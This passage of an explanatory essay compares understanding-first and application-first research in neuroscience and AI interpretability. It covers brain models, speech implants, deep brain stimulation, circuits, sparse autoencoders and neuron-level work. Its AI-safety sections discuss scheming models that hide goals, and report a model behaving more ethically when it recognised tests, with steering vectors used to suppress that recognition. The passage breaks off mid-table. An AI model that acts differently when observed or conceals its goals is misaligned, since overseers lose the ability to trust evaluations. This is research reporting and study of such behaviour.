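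Another 2026 model, OmniMouse, was trained on 150 billion tokens, or small pieces of data, recorded from mice. Its developers found that predictions kept improving with more data, while the gains from enlarging the network levelled off. This finding supports the call in The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain’s complexity* for laboratories to pool their recordings in shared archives.

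### Whether prediction leads to explanation

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. By then, several teams were investing tens of millions of dollars in such predictive models.

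*Breaking the jar*, an essay Brunton wrote with John Tuthill for The Transmitter, had already made a case for including the body. Its best example is a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. The water and the shape of the trout's body produce the whole movement. A network trained on videos of swimming fish might learn to control swimming quite differently from a fish's brain, because it would have to calculate movements that the body produces without input from neurons. Brunton and Tuthill therefore want foundation models to include muscles and forces as well as joint positions.

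Mineault has long supported digital twins, models that imitate a brain closely enough to replace it in some experiments. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research plan he led, recommended building them for the senses, as well as twins with simulated bodies. He and Brunton therefore seem to disagree more about how much a model can explain without a body than about whether bodies matter.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, object that a model can predict accurately without capturing the laws behind what it predicts, which would be true even of a model with a body. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets accurately with a false theory of how they move. More recently, researchers trained a network on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. It predicted the orbits very well but failed at related physics problems, so it had apparently not learned the laws.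 Those laws are far simpler than anything neuroscientists expect to find in a brain. Serre and Pavlick warn that neuroscientists could end up replacing one black box with another of similar complexity.

Predictive models can also hide differences between networks and brains. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-scanning study of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that language models organise meaning differently from people when meaning depends on word order. A model could still score well on ordinary sentences, because most of them make it clear who did what regardless of word order.

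Supporters of predictive models reply that researchers can experiment on the model itself. Andreas Tolias, who led the work on the mouse model, says in *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain* that digital twins allow "limitless in silico experiments", meaning experiments on a computer. A model can process millions of pictures overnight, far more than a mouse can watch in a session.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* shows how this can lead to a discovery. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to design sets of pictures that looked different but should all strongly excite the same neuron, and showed them to the same mice to check that the real neurons responded as predicted. Many neurons divided their part of the visual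 field in two. They responded strongly when one part contained a fixed pattern and the other contained a texture, even if the texture shifted. The researchers could state this finding in a sentence and test it without the network, so here a predictive model did contribute to an explanation.

The last step, returning to the animal, matters because several models can fit the same recordings. In October 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* tested leading models by using each to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range. The models differed on this task, though they had scored similarly on the easier one of predicting brain activity.

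Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University recommends deliberately looking for such disagreements. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he describes making an image of a digit that one model reads as a 3 and another as a 7, then asking people what they see. Ordinary digits don't reveal these disagreements, because people and models all read them correctly.

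None of this guarantees an explanation. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used predictive models to make subtle changes to images that pushed monkeys' neurons into chosen patterns, but this control doesn't reveal what the patterns are for. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes treating the networks as biologists treat flies or mice, by altering them and studying the consequences. Full access makes such experiments easier, but Jonas and Kording had full access to their microprocessor and still couldn't use standard methods to recover how it worked. Whether digital twins lead to explanations will depend on finding better methods for studying them.

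### Stanford's plan for a human digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

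The team will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful fMRI machine can locate activity to within about a millimetre but is slow to register changes, because blood flow takes seconds to respond. A wearable helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields can time activity to the millisecond but can't locate it precisely. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) divides the work into ten campaigns, each adding an area of mental life to the model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them.

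The plan's boldest hypothesis is that a model made to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will achieve a finer resolution than either scanner, comparable to that of electrodes inside the brain. One reason to doubt this is that different patterns of neural activity can produce the same measurement. If a scanner measures a total activity of 20 from a spot with four neurons, each neuron might have an activity of 5, or one might have 20 and the rest none. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Timing and behaviour will rule out some of the possibilities, but the team will need electrode recordings to know whether the model's solution is correct.

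In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan (2026) that the team wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. This is a question about causes, but the planned scans mostly record brain activity without intervention, so researchers would have to test the model's answers on patients, or at least against existing brain stimulation data.

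The project avoids some of the Human Brain Project's mistakes. Its scientists don't need to specify every cell, they can publish useful data after each campaign, and they plan to compare the model with simpler baselines. But the project had barely begun when Stanford announced it, and on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

### Turning attempted speech into text

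Engineers who build speech implants have a much narrower goal. Some people with paralysis know what they want to say but cannot move their mouths well enough to say it. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the part of the brain that controls the mouth, and a computer turns the activity there into text.

In a typical system, the person tries to say a sentence while the electrodes record. Software measures the activity at each electrode in slices of about 20 milliseconds. A neural network, trained on sentences the person has attempted before, estimates which of the 39 or so basic sounds of English the person is trying to make. A language model then combines these estimates with the probability of each word in context. Suppose the person tries to say "the nurse brought my pills". The sounds "p" and "b" need almost the same mouth movements, so the network might wrongly prefer "bills":

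| Word | Probability from brain activity | Probability from context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bills | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| pills | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 |

The product for "pills" is ten times larger, so the computer displays "pills". Part of the system's accuracy therefore comes from knowledge of English rather than of the brain.

Engineers score the systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person was trying to say. Each row in this table describes one person:

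| Team and year | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 2021 | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| University of California, Davis, 2025 | 125,000 | 56 | about 1% |

English speakers usually talk at about 160 words per minute. The last two rows describe the same man, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. By 2025 he had used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. The 1 per cent error rate comes from controlled tests, while the speed comes from his everyday use. Errors are harder to count in everyday use because nobody else knows what he meant to say.

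Some of the progress came from better software, which required no new knowledge of the brain. The Stanford team published its recordings as a benchmark, and in 2024 entrants cut the error rate on it from 9.8 to 5.8 per cent. The winning team combined the outputs of several decoders with a large language model.

But the engineers could not have started without earlier research on the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. In the 1930s the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake patients and located the areas for the lips, jaw and tongue. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos showed that the direction of a monkey's arm movement can be predicted only roughly from one neuron in its motor cortex, but accurately from many. In 2006 researchers found that a man's motor cortex still responded when he tried to move his hand, three years after a spinal injury had paralysed him.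 In 2013 Edward Chang's laboratory showed that speech areas represent the movements of the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx, which gave engineers a good reason to decode attempted movements rather than meanings.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what motor neurons represent. Some think they encode features of a movement, such as its direction, while others think their activity mostly reflects the internal workings of a system that generates movement. A speech decoder can work whichever view is right, as long as different sounds go with different patterns of activity.

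The implants have also contributed to understanding. The Stanford team put some of its electrodes in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech, and found almost no useful information there about the words its volunteer was trying to say. The finding comes from one person and a few square millimetres of cortex. The team might have missed it if it had put every electrode where it expected the best signal.

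### A treatment whose mechanism is still disputed

Deep brain stimulation also began with a practical observation. In the 1980s surgeons treated severe tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They first stimulated the spot electrically to check that they had the right place. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid, a surgeon in Grenoble, noticed that rapid pulses stopped the tremor for as long as they continued. He began leaving battery-powered electrodes in patients' brains, which let doctors adjust the treatment or switch it off.

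Understanding-first research then led to a better target for treating Parkinson's disease. Studies of monkeys had suggested that a small brain structure called the subthalamic nucleus becomes overactive when dopamine is lost. In 1990 Hagai Bergman and colleagues destroyed it in monkeys with a form of the disease, and their movement improved. Surgeons soon began stimulating the same structure in people. In a German trial of 156 patients, published in 2006, quality of life improved by about a quarter with stimulation and hardly changed with drugs alone. One patient died of a brain haemorrhage after surgery.

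Scientists still debate why the treatment works. Because stimulating the nucleus has much the same effect as destroying it, many first thought the pulses silenced its neurons. Later recordings showed that the pulses also excite the fibres leaving the nucleus, so the regions it connects to may receive more signals. Another hypothesis is that the pulses break up an abnormally strong rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second. In 2025 American regulators approved a device that adjusts its pulses according to this kind of rhythm. The device can be useful even if the rhythm is a sign of the disease rather than a cause, as long as the rhythm continues to track the patient's symptoms.

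The lack of an explanation has mattered more in depression. Several small studies without a comparison group had reported good results from stimulating a region under the front of the brain, so a company began a large trial. After six months, 20 per cent of patients with active stimulation had improved substantially, against 17 per cent of those whose devices were off, and the company stopped recruiting at 90 patients. Many patients improved over the next two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, leaving no untreated group for comparison. A surgeon treating tremor can move an electrode and see within seconds whether it helps, but depression may take months to lift, so finding the right place and settings by trial and error is much slower.

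## Reverse-engineering and theory in AI safety

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have tried to use this access to give a full mechanistic explanation of a network. This understanding-first research, called ambitious interpretability, was until recently the main programme of Anthropic's interpretability team, as Lindsey (2026) recalls in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A smaller group of researchers has looked for mathematical theories that would apply to AI systems nobody has built yet.

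### Inside a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to that list:

new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a "query" from the later token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value", mostly from the tokens that match best. The neurons work on one token at a time and compute new information from what is already there. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to give every possible next token a probability. Because each head and neuron adds its output to a shared list, researchers can measure what each one contributed.

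### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find a whole circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". In 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the right name as more likely than the other name.

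To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced the signal along a single route with the one that route would have carried if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the preference for Mary dropped, that route mattered. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

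Experiments like this test an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads that had been doing little took over. Someone who disabled only the main heads might have concluded that they hardly mattered, just as geneticists can delete a useful stretch of DNA and see no harm. Other heads made the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The circuit reproduced most of the behaviour but failed the hardest tests. It also did not explain what the neurons were doing, although the model needed more than its first layer of neurons to do the task.

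### Features and superposition

The neurons were harder to explain because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong unit to study, citing a neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to think that the better unit was the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a pattern across many neurons. For example, one feature might be that the text is in French.

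The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features, and gives each feature its own pattern:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as only 0.5. Sharing neurons among features therefore works best when the features rarely occur together. Neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so its activation is hard to interpret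 on its own.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that tiny networks use superposition when features are rare. It presented superposition as likely in real networks too, but was much more tentative about whether their features would form the same geometric patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do pack features together, researchers have to unpack them before they can trace a circuit. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its first half gives every feature in the dictionary a strength, usually zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises

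loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the feature strengths

λ sets how heavily the loss penalises feature use. With λ = 0.1, a description with a squared error of 0.4 that uses two features, with strengths of 3 and 2, has a loss of 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. A more accurate description with a squared error of 0.05 that uses 20 features, with a total strength of 12, has a loss of 0.05 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.25. Training therefore favours the shorter description.

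The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's true strength is 3, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 2.95, because the lower value reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers then work out what a feature means by looking at the text that activates it most.

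In 2023 Anthropic used this method to break down the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, most of them much easier to describe than the neurons. In 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Amplifying a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that at least some features affect what a model does.

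The dictionaries also have systematic faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never activate. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can find different features. Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can yield features that score well on common measures of interpretability. A tidy feature is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it, a problem similar to that of the neat curves Jonas and Kording got from a microprocessor.

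### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features lists a model's parts but doesn't show how they interact. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing those interactions. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with features trained to take the same inputs and imitate the neurons' outputs. Then, for a single prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. These contributions are shown in an attribution graph. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 5, the graph might show that 4 came from a "Dallas" feature and 1 from a "state" feature.

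Their best-known example is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step rather than a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

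However, each graph covers only one prompt. The method also holds attention fixed, so it does not show why the heads attended to some tokens and not others, and it leaves an error term for whatever the substitute does not reproduce. Anthropic estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Models trained to be easier to explain

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to a great many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many parts of the model as they could without hurting its performance.

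One task is to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, two neurons first process each token. One detects quotes and is positive for either kind of opening quote. The other indicates the type and is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Then, at the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.

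Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`, and the last token's query is 5. The head multiplies the query by each token's detector to get a score, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides by the total to get each token's share of attention:

| Token | Quote detector | Score | Share of attention | Quote type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 5 | 98.7% | +1 |
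| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

The head weights the types by attention and adds them up to get about +0.99, which makes the model output a double quote. If the text had opened with a single quote, the result would have been −0.99. These numbers are made up, but the real circuit follows the same steps, using 12 parts and nine connections. The model still does the task when the researchers replace the activity of every part outside the circuit with that part's average, but it does badly when they remove only the parts in the circuit.

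Understanding another circuit allowed the researchers to predict one of the model's mistakes. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had traced their circuits.

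On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, which is far too much for the models that people actually use. The team has also had trouble scaling them up while keeping them interpretable. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Changing how the sparse model represented the quote type then changed which quotation mark the dense model was more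 likely to produce. Bridges might eventually help explain a narrow part of a large model, such as how it refuses requests, but the team has tried them only on a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on ordinary neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons had measured neurons too late, after the layer had mixed their outputs. When they measured neurons before this mixing, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how a model with eight billion weights makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of autoencoder features, and finding them didn't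 require training an autoencoder.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on this model. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, the researchers could change the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

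Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the strongest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped discover the evidence for superposition but now thinks researchers misread it. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the image network with the cat-and-car neuron had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, at least 99 per cent were.

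Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs have extended an original one. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

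Goodfire tested the idea more formally in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the passages that didn't make the neuron fire were chosen at random, and the task would be harder if they were on the same subject as the passages that did.

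The same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two things that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions, so this result supports a weaker claim than Cammarata's.

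A short description of every neuron would still not explain a complex behaviour. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A single behaviour may need far fewer, as the Dallas circuit did, but explaining everything the largest model does would mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of active neurons at every token, and for their interactions. Biologists had a similar problem with ENCODE, whose long catalogue of active DNA did not explain how a cell works.

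*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that no one outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' best models, because the designs are secret. Even so, the neuron results are good news for ambitious interpretability, because studying a model's own neurons avoids the errors that a substitute for them introduces.

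### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after other researchers had turned to more immediate safety tasks. Gao first argues that understanding a model's mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that behavioural tests cannot. A model that behaves well in every test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means hiding other goals until it is safe to act on them. Both hypotheses predict the same results, so more tests of the same kind won't help much. Gao compares behavioural testing to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly.

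Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. The bracket circuit is a small example, since knowing the mechanism let researchers predict mistakes on inputs they had not tried.

Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for choosing a name has 26 heads of 64 channels each, while newer circuits explain roughly similar behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer circuits come from models built to be easier to understand. On the most demanding tests Gao knows of, every existing method scores zero.

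The first commenter to reply objects that full human understanding is unattainable, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Gao might answer that a person only needs to look up the part relevant to a particular question. But the commenter says that to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing everything. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of complications such as backup heads and heads that push against the right answer. If researchers settle for approximate answers, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious.

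This objection is strong against the word "full" but weaker against Gao's first argument. Researchers might need to find only one scheming mechanism to show that a model is scheming. The objection still applies completely to showing that a model is not scheming, because researchers would have to rule out such a mechanism everywhere in the model. Ambitious interpretability may therefore be much better at confirming a suspicion than at certifying that a model is safe.

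Another commenter defends the programme by arguing that, under the alternatives, developers who find a sign of bad behaviour and train against it may teach the model to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause. The first commenter also wants some researchers to keep working on the ambitious approach, so the two disagree less about what researchers should do than about the underlying philosophy.

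### MIRI's agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, began with theory rather than trained networks. In its agent foundations programme, researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should behave when it is part of the world it reasons about, cannot calculate everything, and may build successors smarter than itself. *Embedded Agency*, which describes four forms of Goodhart's law, came out of this work. MIRI compared working on AI safety without such a theory to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had worked out calculus or gravity. Engineers could build more powerful rockets but would not know where to point them.

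MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. It seems reasonable to give a 10 per cent probability that a digit of pi nobody has calculated is 7, even though the answer is already fixed. Its researchers proved that an algorithm can assign probabilities to mathematical statements so well that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from it without risking unlimited losses. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has turned it into a method for aligning a real system.

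MIRI changed course mainly because it thought time was running out, so the change is not strong evidence that its research questions were the wrong ones. In 2020 it reported that another set of research projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed. By early 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system, and they gave priority to persuading the public and governments to prevent that. The agent foundations team left that year to continue its work independently. In 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book calling for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

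### The Alignment Research Center's formal explanations

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its researchers want to define "explanation" precisely enough that a computer could find and check explanations, so that no person would have to keep all the details in mind. If this worked, it would avoid the objection to Gao. Proofs about large networks are probably infeasible, so ARC looks for "heuristic arguments", which give a best estimate and can change when someone points out something new.

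Two things are assumed to be independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model would do something catastrophic only if two internal conditions held at once, and each holds on one input in 10,000. The first estimate of how often both hold is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. A million random tests would probably find nothing. But if researchers analyze the network and find that the same feature triggers both conditions, the estimate might rise to nearly one in 10,000.

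In 2024 ARC tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that modelled the networks' activations did better than random sampling, but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output. ARC now aims to match the accuracy of random sampling by analysing a network's structure, using the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lacked full explanations. Commercial models have many billions of parameters, so ARC is a long way from its goal.

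### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns which solution a network will learn when several fit the data. It gives each solution a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = n × average error + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. In this formula λ is the learning coefficient, which measures a solution's effective complexity. It is low if many changes to the weights would leave the network's behaviour almost the same. Suppose a simple solution has an average error of 0.100 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.099 and a λ of 50:

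| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 69 = 169 | 99 + 345 = 444 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 + 138 = 100,138 | 99,000 + 691 = 99,691 |

The theory predicts that a learner will use the simple solution when it has little data and can switch abruptly to the complex one as it gets more. This matters for safety because a model might behave well for one reason early in training and for a different reason later.

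Researchers have used estimates of λ to identify distinct stages in the training of small language models, an approach called developmental interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) supports the general idea that learning theory could help interpretability. It observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that networks have learned and said much less about how and why those mechanisms form.

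The formula describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Real training adjusts one set of weights step by step and may never reach the solution with the lowest score. Gao lists the theory among the promising directions for ambitious interpretability, as a possible explanation of how models generalise. Nobody has yet used it to predict that a large commercial model would learn a dangerous goal.

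## Interpretability research judged by safety tasks

Gao was defending the ambitious programme against researchers who had recently left it. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team that had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks announced that it now worked on more immediate safety problems. A year later Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Google DeepMind's researchers call their approach pragmatic interpretability. They pick a safety problem first, measure progress on proxy tasks and use whatever method works, even if it explains little about the network.

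### A goal, a proxy task and a time limit

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and seven colleagues set out the approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The researchers then derive a proxy task from this goal. For example, they might take a current model that behaves differently under test and try to make it stop. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

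They then start with the easiest methods, such as rewording the prompt, writing the first few words of the model's answer for it, or reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They develop more complicated methods only when these fail.

Some projects start from curiosity instead. For these, the team recommends a fixed period of exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a search for a task that shows the insight is real, such as correctly predicting the effect of changing part of the network. Researchers who can't find such a task may extend the period once, but should then try something else. The team also advises against exploring in very small models, because a discovery there may not hold in larger ones. One such model is GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found the circuit for choosing a name.

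Nanda and his colleagues work this way partly because of a possible deadline. They want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results that would arrive in two to five. But they would want frequent feedback even if they had 20 years, because they think it speeds up research.

### The disappointing results from sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. New designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team made more progress once it asked what autoencoders could do.

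One test used probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A high total means the property being detected is probably present. A probe can instead use the strengths of a few autoencoder features. The team expected this second kind to work better on unfamiliar inputs because its features have recognisable meanings, whereas an ordinary probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

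That prediction was mostly wrong. In experiments the team published in March 2025, ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt outside their training data. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features learned the training examples but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen information. The team mentions one result in favour of autoencoders, on detecting personal data, but they did worse on that task too when the text was all in English.

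Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for coming up with hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model. For example, they helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools do better. The team therefore moved most of its effort elsewhere.

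These results are good evidence against using autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability as a whole. A probe can work perfectly without explaining anything, so its better performance doesn't show that an explanation is false. The work on single neurons that partly revived hopes for the ambitious programme also came later. The team's other reasons for changing direction included autoencoder errors that showed no sign of disappearing and the growing number of models that reason at length and use tools. It still describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not want everyone to stop pursuing it.

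Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the field should have expected this. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he doubted the mechanistic approach. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, he argued that researchers probably can't compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. This argument, like the similar objection to Gao, counts mainly against complete explanations. Hendrycks preferred to start from the patterns across a whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, without first explaining each part. Google DeepMind's favourite example of useful interpretability uses this approach.

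### A model that recognised its tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate fell to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave with real users.

Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress this recognition. They gave the model one prompt that described a test and another that described a conversation with a real user, and recorded its activations for each. The difference between the two is a rough representation of "this is a test". The researchers then subtracted it from the model's activations during the evaluations. With three made-up activations, the arithmetic looks like this:

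| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about a test | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt about a real user | 1 | 1 | 3 |
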